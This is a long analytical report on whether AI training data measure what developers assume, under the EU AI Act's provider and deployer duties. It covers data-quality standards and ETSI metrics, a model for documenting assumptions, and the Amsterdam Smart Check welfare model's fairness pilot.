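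Alerts can also change the label. The consensus definition counts an infection as suspected when clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, the patient may meet the definition, and the alert will then count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. But all four systems had already used alerts from the old version, so their earlier rates may include the same effect.

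### Who is responsible after a change

Under Article 26(4) of the AI Act, a deployer that controls the input data for a high-risk system must make sure those data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Input data are what the system processes in use. If an EU hospital used a high-risk sepsis model that needed an early blood count, this duty would give it a reason to check how often the result arrives in time. The duty doesn't cover the training labels, so the hospital could supply complete, accurate inputs to a model whose sepsis labels came from another hospital's billing records.

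A company that changes a system can take on the provider's much heavier duties, including those on data. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a vendor sells a tool only for estimating how many staff a business will need to replace, and a customer starts using the individual scores to decide promotions. The customer would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changed no code.

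The original provider must then cooperate with the new one. Since the 2026 amendments, this explicitly includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing, where relevant. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. That exception protects vendors from customers who ignore their instructions, but it leaves the new provider responsible for an assumption about what the data measure, with no right under this paragraph to learn how the original data were produced.

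A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the AI Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to assess current employees for promotion, adds attendance and performance data, and has the software analyse video recordings. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it.

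Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for every job it advertises, retrain it on the latest 12 months of applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying language model. All four changes could put a measurement assumption back in question, whatever their legal status. Evidence that a score reflects competence at a checkout doesn't show that it reflects competence in accounts. A lower cut-off makes the decision depend on differences between applicants who may never have been studied.

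Schnurr points out that a provider can choose how broadly to define its initial assessment, and therefore which later changes count as planned. A broad assessment is useful if the provider has tested the system under each condition the assessment lists. Otherwise, the provider has only approved untested assumptions in advance.

Updating one system can also make another perform worse, even if the second hasn't changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second sets looser alarm thresholds for patients whom the first rates as low-risk. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer patients, following a plan it declared in advance, and its scores become more accurate. But the second vendor validated its thresholds against the old scores, so its alarms may get worse.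 Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

### When an updated system is still the same system

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, Ferrario (2026) argues that these rules depend on judgements about identity. A provider has to decide whether an updated system is still the one it assessed, and sometimes whether evidence about one copy applies to another. Ferrario describes a hospital triage system during an outbreak of respiratory disease that mainly affects older patients. The provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable. The provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree.

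Ferrario considers a system the same if it keeps its function, the requirements that define proper functioning, and the degree to which it meets them. Unless the provider had planned for such changes, the triage system would probably fail this test, because the fairness constraints changed its requirements. The same criteria apply to whether two copies are the same system at a given moment, for which Ferrario finds no auditable test in the Act itself. The locally trained versions of Epic's model at Michigan and Emory would arguably be different systems under one name, since they perform the same function to different standards.

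Ferrario also proposes summarising how well a system meets its requirements as a single level, tracked over time. That is a poor way to monitor measurement assumptions, because good accuracy could offset a label that no longer means what it did. Ferrario's call for more precise, testable statements of intended purpose is more useful, since a hospital can't tell whether the purpose has changed if nobody described it clearly.

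AI agents, which take a series of actions with little supervision, make the original system even harder to define. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries at release, fairly stable risks and clearly divided responsibilities. They describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. With newer models and better oversight tools, the agent did much better in Anthropic's offices than it had at first. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console, so its success with one group of customers was poor evidence of how it would do with another.

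Agents also choose some of their own data. Suppose the care company asks an agent to prepare a file on each applicant, and the agent searches for news stories and social media posts. Relying on each source means making a new assumption, such as that a post belongs to the right person or that people without posts have nothing to hide. Article 10 covers data for training, validation and testing, so it probably wouldn't apply to what the agent finds. Article 26(4) would apply only as far as the company controlled the inputs, and it is debatable whether a company controls sources that its agent picks.

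A system's effective purpose can also change through its own behaviour. Schnurr considers the rule on repurposing poorly suited to such systems, because they may end up performing a high-risk task that nobody chose to give them. The Commission's draft guidelines address part of this problem. According to Arthur Cox, they extend high-risk classification to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Until the rules are clearer, a company can give its agent a fixed list of permitted sources and treat each addition to the list as it would a new column in the training data.

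### Which assumptions to reopen

An organisation can compare its current practice with the use-case definition every few months and whenever someone proposes a change. If the two differ, it should suspend the affected use until it has rechecked the relevant assumptions, or continue only where the old evidence still applies.

| Change | Assumptions to reopen | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| New site | The site records inputs and outcomes in the same way, and the threshold suits it | Scores that staff can't see, compared with local outcomes before anyone uses them |
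| New population | The patterns and the label's errors are the same for these people | The share of cases unlike past ones, and errors by group |
| New recording practice | Each column still means what it did | Missing values, sudden jumps, and a dated list of changes to forms and codes |
| New action | The action doesn't produce the outcome, and its errors are acceptable | Outcomes for people with similar scores who were treated differently |
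| New purpose | All of them, starting with the construct | Who looks at the scores, and for what decisions |
| Update to the model or a linked system | Thresholds and later systems still suit the scores | Old and new scores for the same past cases |
| New source for an agent | What the source measures, and about whom | A log of every source the agent uses |

Some checks need a number that triggers a review. Suppose 12% of new staff at the care company's existing homes leave within three months. If the ten new homes hire 100 people and the same underlying rate applies, between 6 and 18 of them would usually leave that early. The company could agree to investigate if more than 18 do, which would give it a warning nine months before it could check the full forecast. It should start with the payroll records, because the new homes may count transfers as departures.

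## How to write the assumptions down and how to judge the record

An organisation can compare its current practice with its original assumptions only if somebody wrote them down. An assumption record lists the measurement assumptions behind a system, the evidence for each, and the uses that the evidence supports. Its readers may include managers who never met the data team and officials who read it after a complaint, so it has to make sense without its authors there to explain it.

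### The fields, with a weak entry and a strong one

Each entry covers one assumption and has nine fields. The care company's first entry is about the assumption that started its project, that assistants who leave early can't do the job. The table shows a weak and a strong version of that entry.

| Field | Weak entry | Strong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Candidate quality | Ability to do a care assistant's job, including moving residents safely, giving medicines correctly and noticing illness |
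| Label | Attrition flag | Payroll has a leaving date within 12 months of the first shift |
| How the record arose | HR system export | Payroll enters the date to stop paying someone and doesn't ask why they left. Some homes keep leavers on the books for occasional shifts |
| People covered | All staff, three years | Permanent care assistants who started at least 12 months before the export. No rejected applicants, and almost nobody who can't work nights |
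| How the two come apart | Some noise is expected | Capable people leave because of pay, buses, shifts and nursing courses. Some people who can't do the job stay |
| Evidence | Data 99.8% complete; AU-ROC 0.71 on held-out files | Supervisors judged 200 files and found that 40% of leavers and 5% of stayers could not do the job. The label wrongly marks 12% of capable day staff and 36% of capable night staff |
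| Permitted use | Supporting recruitment | None. Nobody may rank, reject or describe a person as less able because of this label |
| Owner | Data science team | The head of care, who can have the scores switched off |
| What would reopen it | Annual review | A new definition that supervisors apply consistently, or exit interviews that separate the reasons for leaving |

Everything in the weak entry could be true, but the entry is so vague that almost no evidence could show it to be false. "Some noise is expected" fits a label that is wrong about one leaver in a hundred, and it also fits this one, which is wrong about sixty in a hundred. A reader can check the statements in the strong entry, sometimes with one phone call to payroll.

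Neither figure in the weak entry's evidence field is relevant to the assumption. The first shows that the file has few blanks. A model could achieve the second using only which home each person worked in.

The strong entry ends with a decision not to use leaving dates to find better staff, and the company should keep the entry for that reason. In two years, a new manager will notice that the company holds thousands of these dates and suggest using them for that purpose. If the data team has deleted the failed assumption, someone will have to disprove it again, and the company may use the dates before anyone does.

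A second entry covers the use the company kept, which is estimating how many posts it will have to fill. The construct is now a vacancy, and the leaving date measures it almost directly. The two still differ when someone moves to a sister home, which empties one post and fills another, or when a home keeps a leaver in its records. The evidence is the accuracy of the forecasts in the ten homes kept out of training. The head of recruitment owns the entry, which would be reopened if the company added a home, payroll changed its codes or someone asked to see individual scores.

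When the team fills in "people covered" for this second entry, it can see that the label describes only the first 12 months of employment, although the company also loses assistants who have worked there for years. The permitted use therefore has to be narrower than "next year's vacancies". The forecast covers replacements for recent recruits, and the company needs another source to estimate how many longer-serving assistants it will have to replace.

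The data team can't write all this alone. A payroll clerk knows when leaving dates are entered and who forgets to enter them, home managers know why people leave, and experienced carers can describe competent work. The team should complete and date the first five fields before it tests anything, because people who have seen the results tend to remember expecting them. It should add later changes as new dated lines and leave the old ones readable.

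The label always needs a full entry, but not every input column does. To decide whether an input needs one, the team can retrain the model without that column and count how many people's outcomes change. Suppose applicants tick a box for "previous care experience", and some who nursed a parent at home tick it while others don't. If removing the box changes few shortlisting decisions, one line about the ambiguity is enough. If it changes many, or changes them mostly for one group, the company should write a full entry and ask a sample of applicants what they meant.

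### What Annex IV requires

Article 11 of the AI Act requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system or puts it into service, and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the provider must describe the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, including assumptions about the people it intends the system to be used on, and state what the system optimises for. For training data, the annex calls for datasheets that cover the data's origin, scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected them, and how it labelled and cleaned them. The documentation must also cover the system's limitations, including its accuracy for specific groups.

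Most of the nine fields fit somewhere in that list. The evidence field fits least well, because the annex requires a rationale for a choice but doesn't expressly require evidence that each assumption is true. For example, "We chose leaving dates because payroll already held them" is a rationale, but it isn't evidence that the assumption behind the choice is true. The annex also doesn't require a named owner for each assumption, though Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to set out staff responsibilities in general.

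For recruitment tools, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, and authorities can ask for the documentation afterwards. The care company would therefore judge its own record before anyone outside the company saw it.

A ready-made list of checks may not include one on what the training data measure. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's duties into checks that someone can carry out and document. Its nine checks on privacy and data governance cover matters such as encryption, access rights, consent and the logging of changes to data, but not what the data measure. Under transparency, the auditor checks that the provider has disclosed its assumptions, and the documentation checks cover the origin, quality and limitations of each dataset. The paper doesn't present the list as exhaustive, but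 a provider could pass all nine data-governance checks with the weak entry above.

### Which data do we need, or what do the data mean?

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published one of the few official guides to complying with Article 10. It came from the country's regulatory sandbox, a pilot in which companies and officials worked through the Act together. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA plans to update it for the 2026 amendments.

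AESIA maps point (d), on assumptions, to a short passage called "Information requirements", which describes how to establish "what information we need to feed our AI system". In its example, the developer of a smart insulin pump starts from the goal of determining how much insulin a diabetic patient needs at a given time, and concludes that the system needs data such as blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen.

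This reading is defensible. A team has to know what information it needs before it can check whether a column supplies it, and the Act's phrase "supposed to measure" can refer to a plan. A small company can list the information it needs in an afternoon, and an inspector can compare that list with the data. AESIA's guide also covers labelling and bias in separate sections, so a developer who follows the whole guide has other chances to ask what a label means.

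The fuller reading, under which the developer must state why the data mean what it takes them to mean, fits the legal text better. Point (d) concerns assumptions, which can be false. A list of required data can be incomplete, but an entry such as "we need blood sugar" isn't a claim about any dataset. Point (e) already requires the provider to assess whether the data sets it needs are available, large enough and suitable, so (d) would add little under the narrow reading. The narrow reading would also have missed the best-known failure, because the developer of the software that ranked patients by predicted spending could have accurately listed diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs as its information requirements.

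Even for an insulin pump, the training data may not measure exactly what the use case requires. Continuous glucose monitors usually measure sugar in the fluid under the skin, which lags blood sugar by some minutes. When a patient's blood sugar is falling fast, the reading can be too high, and a pump that treats it as current may give insulin at the wrong moment. Similarly, if the labels are the doses that past patients took, the model learns to predict those doses, which may differ from the doses the patients needed.

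AESIA's worked example on data quality concerns a system that helps an employer decide who most deserves a promotion. The suggested checks include whether every employee has a status and a joining date, whether only former employees have a leaving date, and whether each leaving date is later than the joining date. These checks catch real errors, but they don't establish whether anything in the files shows who deserves a promotion, and the example doesn't define "deserves".

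A developer can use both readings in turn. The team first takes the constructs for the record from the list of needed information, then asks which column stands for each construct and how the column could differ from it.

### The draft European standard and ISO/IEC 5259

Technical standards will influence which interpretation companies adopt. According to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, organisations that follow harmonised standards may presume that their systems meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 40, this presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers a requirement, and it begins once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard.

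The most relevant standard here is prEN 18284, on dataset quality and governance. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are developing it through a joint committee. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, it will contain requirements and guidance for creating and managing datasets, including design choices, collection and preparation. It will also define metrics for characteristics such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

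The draft is confidential. The fullest public outline is in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a set of slides by the mathematician who convened the working group. The slides list the draft's headings as of June 2025, which run from dataset governance through raw data, annotations, release and maintenance to the use of datasets in AI, with an emphasis on the "semantic independence" of testing data. The governance chapter refers to Article 10(2), so assumptions are most likely to appear there. Davenport asked for more input on governance in particular, which suggests that this part was less settled than others.

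Progress has been slow since the project began in September 2024. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the working group was still adjusting the text and aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed the standard as under development. The final stages can move faster. A companion standard on quality management fell short of approval in an enquiry that closed in January with 1,288 comments, but was published by July.

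Anyone who thinks the draft neglects measurement may have little time to change it. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided as an exceptional measure that if the enquiry on a draft is positive, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version, so even a good objection could have no effect until the second edition.

Until the standard appears, companies can use the international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1* (2024) provides terminology and examples, and *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) describes a process for ensuring quality, including ways to organise labelling. A good process can ensure that every rater follows the same written instruction, but the care company would still have to find out whether its instruction, "choose patient if the writer stayed calm", describes patience in care work.

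Definitions of data quality are often broad enough to cover what the data mean. AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, summarises several standards, including ISO 5259, as defining quality by how well data satisfy stated and implicit needs under specific conditions of use. If the company needs to recognise competence, leaving dates are poor data by that definition, however complete they are. AESIA defines quality less helpfully, as fitness for the purpose for which the data were "defined or collected". Leaving dates meet that definition, because payroll collected them to know when to stop paying people and they suit that purpose.

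A company also needs a way to measure whether data meet the definition. iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* describes a European technical report that adapts its measures from the ISO models. A measure's name can be ambiguous. "Correctness" could mean that a label matches the dates in payroll records or that it matches what the developer assumes it represents.

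### ETSI's formulas, applied to the care company's label

In May 2026 ETSI, another European standards body, published formulas that anyone can read. Its *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) defines 18 metrics and tries them on two public datasets. Diego Lopez, who chairs the responsible committee, says the metrics give quantitative evidence of whether a dataset suits its intended purpose (quoted in Markovic, *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, 2026).

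Most of the 18 metrics measure other things. Completeness is the share of required cells that contain a value. Consistency is the share of records that obey rules, such as the rule that someone who never married can't be listed as a husband. Other metrics cover duplicates, delays, access, encryption and documentation of where the data came from.

Two metrics could test meaning. Label quality is the share of labels that match a "gold standard", which ETSI describes as a truth validated by experts. Measurement bias is the average difference between observed values and true or expected ones. Both depend on what the assessor uses as the truth. The table applies them to the care company's figures per 1,000 past hires.

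| Metric | What the company compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Required cells with filled cells | 100%, if no file has a gap |
| Consistency | Leaving dates with starting dates | 100%, if nobody left before starting |
| Label quality, against payroll | The label with payroll's dates | 100% |
| Label quality, against supervisors | The label with supervisors' verdicts on who could not do the job | 78.5% |
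| Measurement bias, against supervisors | The share marked by the label with the share who could not do the job | +14.5 points overall, +6.5 for day staff, +26.5 for night staff |

The third and fourth rows use the same formula. The company gets a perfect score when it compares the label with the payroll dates used to make it, and a much lower score when it uses a second measure of competence.

The 78.5% figure makes the leaving label look better than it is. The supervisors judged 845 of every 1,000 past hires able to do the job, so a label that marked everyone as capable would agree with them 84.5% of the time, more often than the leaving label does. An assessor who sees only "label quality 78.5%" cannot tell this, and should ask for the two error rates separately.

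Combining scores makes the problem worse. In its case study of aircraft engines, ETSI calculates an "integrity" score as the plain average of completeness, accuracy and consistency. If the company measured accuracy against the supervisors' verdicts, it could report an integrity score of (100 + 78.5 + 100) / 3, or about 93%. Mukundan and colleagues warn against this kind of averaging because strong evidence on one question can hide a serious weakness on another.

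ETSI's own trials show how hard it is to find independent values to check data against. The label in its census dataset records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. ETSI tested the label's quality on the 153 people with capital gains above $50,000, found that all of them had the high-income label, and reported a score of 100%. Those 153 people are about 0.5% of the 32,561 records, and the check only compares one answer in the file with another. In its engine sensor dataset, ETSI used the average reading across all 100 engines as the expected value and found that engine 5 read 2.5 units high. If every sensor had read 20 units too high, the average would have risen by the same amount and the result would still have been 2.5.

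ETSI acknowledges that developers often can't calculate the true accuracy of data about people without an outside source, such as tax records for checking incomes. Lopez's claim therefore holds only for developers who have such a source. Others can use the metrics to find blanks, contradictions and duplicates. These checks are worth doing before an audit but can't replace one.

### Datasheets, bank guidance, NIST and the Validity Case

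Four other formats ask for parts of an assumption record, and they differ mainly in what they take as their subject.

Datasheets for Datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first proposed in 2018, sets out questions for a dataset's creators to answer about why they made it, what each record represents, what is missing, and which tasks it should not be used for. One question that is especially useful for measurement is whether the data were observed directly, reported by people, or inferred from other data, and in the last two cases whether anyone verified them. A good datasheet supplies most of "how the record arose" and "people covered". But one dataset can serve many systems, and an excellent datasheet for the company's personnel files could omit competence because nobody had yet thought of using the files to judge it.

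In their 2011 guidance on models, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said that US banks should identify, justify and document any proxies they use for data. They also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are objective about the model and have enough standing to get it changed. This second demand may be more valuable, because a team can write a justification for almost any proxy if nobody has the authority to reject it. A bank should check which guidance its regulator applies now before relying on the 2011 text, but both demands suit any developer.

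MEASURE 2.5, part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, covers showing that a system is valid and reliable before release. According to Mukundan and colleagues, NIST's accompanying Playbook distinguishes construct, internal and external validity, and discusses proxies for qualities such as hireability and honesty. It also recommends that organisations document their assumptions, consult experts in the field, and respond when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was tested. Of the official texts here, this guidance most directly addresses whether data mean what a developer says they mean, but it is voluntary, and a company can skip it without giving a reason.

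The Validity Case, which Mukundan and colleagues propose themselves, starts from a claim about a person and follows it to a decision. The institution answers seven questions:

- What claim will support the decision?
- Do the observations support that meaning?
- What could undermine the inference?
- Why does the evidence apply to these people and this setting?
- How much reliance is justified?
- Who must answer a challenge?
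- When must reliance change?

The fifth and sixth questions go beyond the nine fields. The fifth requires the institution to compare the proposed use with feasible alternatives, such as having managers read the forms. The sixth concerns applicants, who need reasons they can understand and a reviewer who can disregard the score and correct the decision. A company that uses the nine fields for decisions about individuals should add both questions.

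The proposal also has providers supply evidence of what a system can do and where it fails, deployers justify its use on their own site, and a designated assessor examine whether the evidence supports the claim. If the care company sold its tool to another chain, it could describe its payroll records, but the buyer would have to find out how its own homes record departures. The claims under review include any implied by what the screen shows or how managers habitually use the tool, whatever the documentation states. So if the record supports only a company-wide forecast, the software should show managers a total and no individual scores, because a limit stated only in a technical file may have little effect on decisions.

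Mukundan and colleagues add that "a completed template alone provides no assurance", and they include their own template in this. The same applies to the nine fields, so any assurance also depends on how someone reads the completed fields.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor should check a few cases before reading the whole record. For the care company, the assessor could pick five people whom the label marks as early leavers, ask payroll where each leaving date came from, and ask the home what happened. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they quickly show whether the people who wrote "how the record arose" ever checked actual cases. The assessor should also compare the dates of the entries with the dates of the tests. If every field dates from the week before release, the team probably wrote the assumptions to fit the results.

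| Question | An answer that should worry the assessor | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What does the label stand for? | "Quality", or the name of the column | Nobody has chosen a construct, so no evidence can count against it |
| Who made each record, and for what purpose? | "It comes from the HR system" | The team hasn't traced the records to the people who made them |
| Whose outcomes are missing? | "The data are complete" | Every cell can be full although nobody rejected is in the file |
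| What would you have seen if the assumption were false? | "Accuracy would have dropped" | Accuracy against the label stays the same whatever the label means |
| What did you compare the label with? | Another column from the same office, or the same managers' opinions | The two can share a fault |
| For which people is the label most often wrong? | "Error rates are equal across groups" | The team probably measured those errors against the label itself |
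| Which other labels did you try? | "This one was the easiest to predict" | Ease of prediction isn't a reason to believe a label |
| Which uses did the evidence rule out? | "None" | Either the evidence was unusually good or nobody was willing to refuse |
| What do users see? | "The limits are in the documentation" | Managers act on the screen in front of them |
| Who can stop the system? | The person whose bonus depends on its release | That person has a reason to find the evidence sufficient |

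One bad answer isn't enough to reject a system. A label that was easy to predict may also be valid, and some uses need very little evidence. The assessor should ask how much each answer matters for the intended use. Missing data on rejected applicants hardly matter if the company only forecasts how many recruits it will have to replace, but they are a reason to stop if managers use the same scores to decide whom to interview.

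Admissions of ignorance deserve more credit than they usually get, provided the developer also restricts the tool's use accordingly. "We don't know how rejected applicants would have done, so nobody loses an interview because of the score" is a sound answer. If the tool already rejects people, "Further research is needed" is inadequate because it doesn't restrict that use.

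## Whether written assumptions prevent failures

The case for assumption records depends on three claims: that developers who write their assumptions down will notice mistakes in them, that outsiders who read the record will catch mistakes the developers missed, and that people affected by the system will be better off as a result. The first can be true without the third, since a team may notice that its label is poor and release the system anyway. The evidence for all three is limited, and there is least for the third.

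### What practitioners do and write down

In *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the EU who work on machine learning products, from data labellers to managers. In November 2024 they sent an anonymous questionnaire to contacts at more than 50 organisations and asked them to pass it on. Of the 250 people who started it, 185 from 24 countries finished. The questions were about daily work and never mentioned legal duties, because mentioning them might have led people to exaggerate their compliance.

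Two thirds of respondents filled in missing values, 54% aligned the data with the project's goals, and half checked accuracy, for example by testing whether numbers fell within a plausible range. When asked what problems they faced, 43% named missing values, 41% a lack of documentation, 37% privacy, 33% incorrect values and 30% bias.

The list of practices did not include checking whether a column measures what the team thinks it does. The closest option was aligning data with the project's goals, but a data scientist at the care company could have ticked that after choosing leaving dates because the finance director wanted lower turnover. The researchers took the options from a table that matches qualities of data, such as completeness, to provisions of the AI Act. The table cites points (e), (f) and (g) of Article 10(2), but not point (d), which covers assumptions. If specialists in data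 law can overlook that point, developers probably will too.

The most common reason respondents gave for fixing data problems, cited by 68%, was the problems' effect on the model's performance. A team that fixes data only for this reason has no reason to question a label that the model already predicts well.

Respondents who worked with legal teams knew about twice as many aspects of data protection as those who didn't (3.8 against 1.9 on average). Lawyers may have taught them, or companies with sensitive data may hire more lawyers and more careful staff. Respondents who took steps to represent groups fairly were also more likely to report bias as a problem (a correlation of 0.58). Wang and colleagues think that teams take these steps where the problem is already visible. For the same reason, comparing the number of known errors in documented and undocumented systems would be misleading,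 since the documented ones might well have more.

The sample came from the researchers' networks, and nearly 30% of respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees, so smaller companies may do less than these figures suggest.

Studies of public documentation had similar results. In 2024 Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. Yang and colleagues examined 7,433 dataset cards from the same site and found that authors wrote least about considerations for using the data. Most of these models and datasets are unrelated to high-risk systems, but a doubtful assumption would be most likely to appear in the neglected sections.

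These studies all measure what people do or write, not what they notice while writing. A direct test would give similar teams the same flawed label, ask half of them to complete an assumption record, and count how many in each group reject the label.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department documented a model thoroughly and then let outsiders examine it, so the case is unusually informative about whether outsiders can catch mistakes. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in June 2025.

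When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's choice of whom to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a higher share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that it also wanted to keep people out of debt, because recipients have to repay any money they weren't entitled to. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save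 €2.4 million a year.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The label was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that staff could interpret this subjectively. An investigation could end in a rejection, a smaller payment or a request to correct the paperwork, so an "investigation-worthy" case did not necessarily involve fraud.

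The training data also covered only people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. More than half of them carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. When the model screens everyone, a smaller share of people will deserve investigation, so a larger share of its flags will be wrong. Suppose 70 of 1,000 new applications deserve investigation, and the model makes errors at the rates Lighthouse Reports found for Dutch applicants in the first version. It will correctly flag about 31 of the 70 and wrongly flag about 240 of the other 930. Nearly nine in ten flags will be wrong, compared with four in ten in the data that produced those error rates.

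### Which errors the city chose to equalise

The city checked whether the model treated groups equally, which required choosing a measure of unfairness. Lighthouse Reports calculated several such measures for the model's first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
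| Wrong flags as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the second measure the model was harder on Dutch applicants, and by the others it was harder on non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical because it requires outcomes only for people the model flags, so the city didn't have to know how many problems the model missed.

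However, every measure except the first depends on the label. The table implies that staff had judged about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants to be worth investigating. If staff were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some flags that counted as correct were wrong, and the model was more unfair than it appears from the figures.

### The safeguards and the pilot

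Amsterdam took far more precautions than most organisations. It used a model whose predictions people can interpret, left out gender and nationality, carried out data protection and human rights assessments, and planned to train staff not to trust the scores too much. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the project in March 2022, even though the city had removed age and other variables in response to its criticism. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

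The city then scored about a year's worth of applications and had experts recheck those the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. It also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The city found that the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, so it reweighted the training data. Among cases that merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This nearly eliminated the gap in tests. In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications.

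| Stage | Nationality with more wrong flags | Sex with more wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Roughly equal | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often, a group the city had not checked.

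Some or all of the reversal may have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women. Chance alone would produce a difference of 22% or more about one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would do so only about one time in 30. The pilot may therefore have been too small to show whether the model was fair or biased.

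Accounts of the model's performance also conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely more likely than caseworkers to identify applications that deserved one. But according to an account of the project on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method, and its bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may have used different baselines. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the model with the caseworkers directly.

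Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city had required that the model not discriminate, and it couldn't be certain that the model met this requirement. The city council agreed with the decision the following April.

### Whether the process failed or worked

The process failed to produce a fair and useful model, but it stopped a doubtful one within months. The project manager had wanted about another year of testing, and the city could have kept the system running in the meantime. Applicants in the pilot still risked some harm, since a wrong flag could now lead to a real investigation.

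Written documentation was only part of what helped. The officials and consultants who reviewed the project approved it, and the problems became clear when the city compared the model's flags with investigators' findings. The objections that held up best came from people who questioned the premise. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave other groups, such as women with a migration background, worse off.

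Before the pilot, Amsterdam had also noted that its labels were subjective, and it knew they came from past investigations. Reweighting changed how much each case counted but didn't change its label. An assumption record that only listed these weaknesses would probably have changed nothing. It might have helped if it had tied them to a rule, for example that nobody would use the 0.56 cut-off on ordinary applicants until the city had tested it on a random sample of them.

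Documentation can also keep making claims that the evidence no longer supports. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it can judge applications better than staff. Someone who relied on the register would learn what the city believed before the pilot but not why it stopped.

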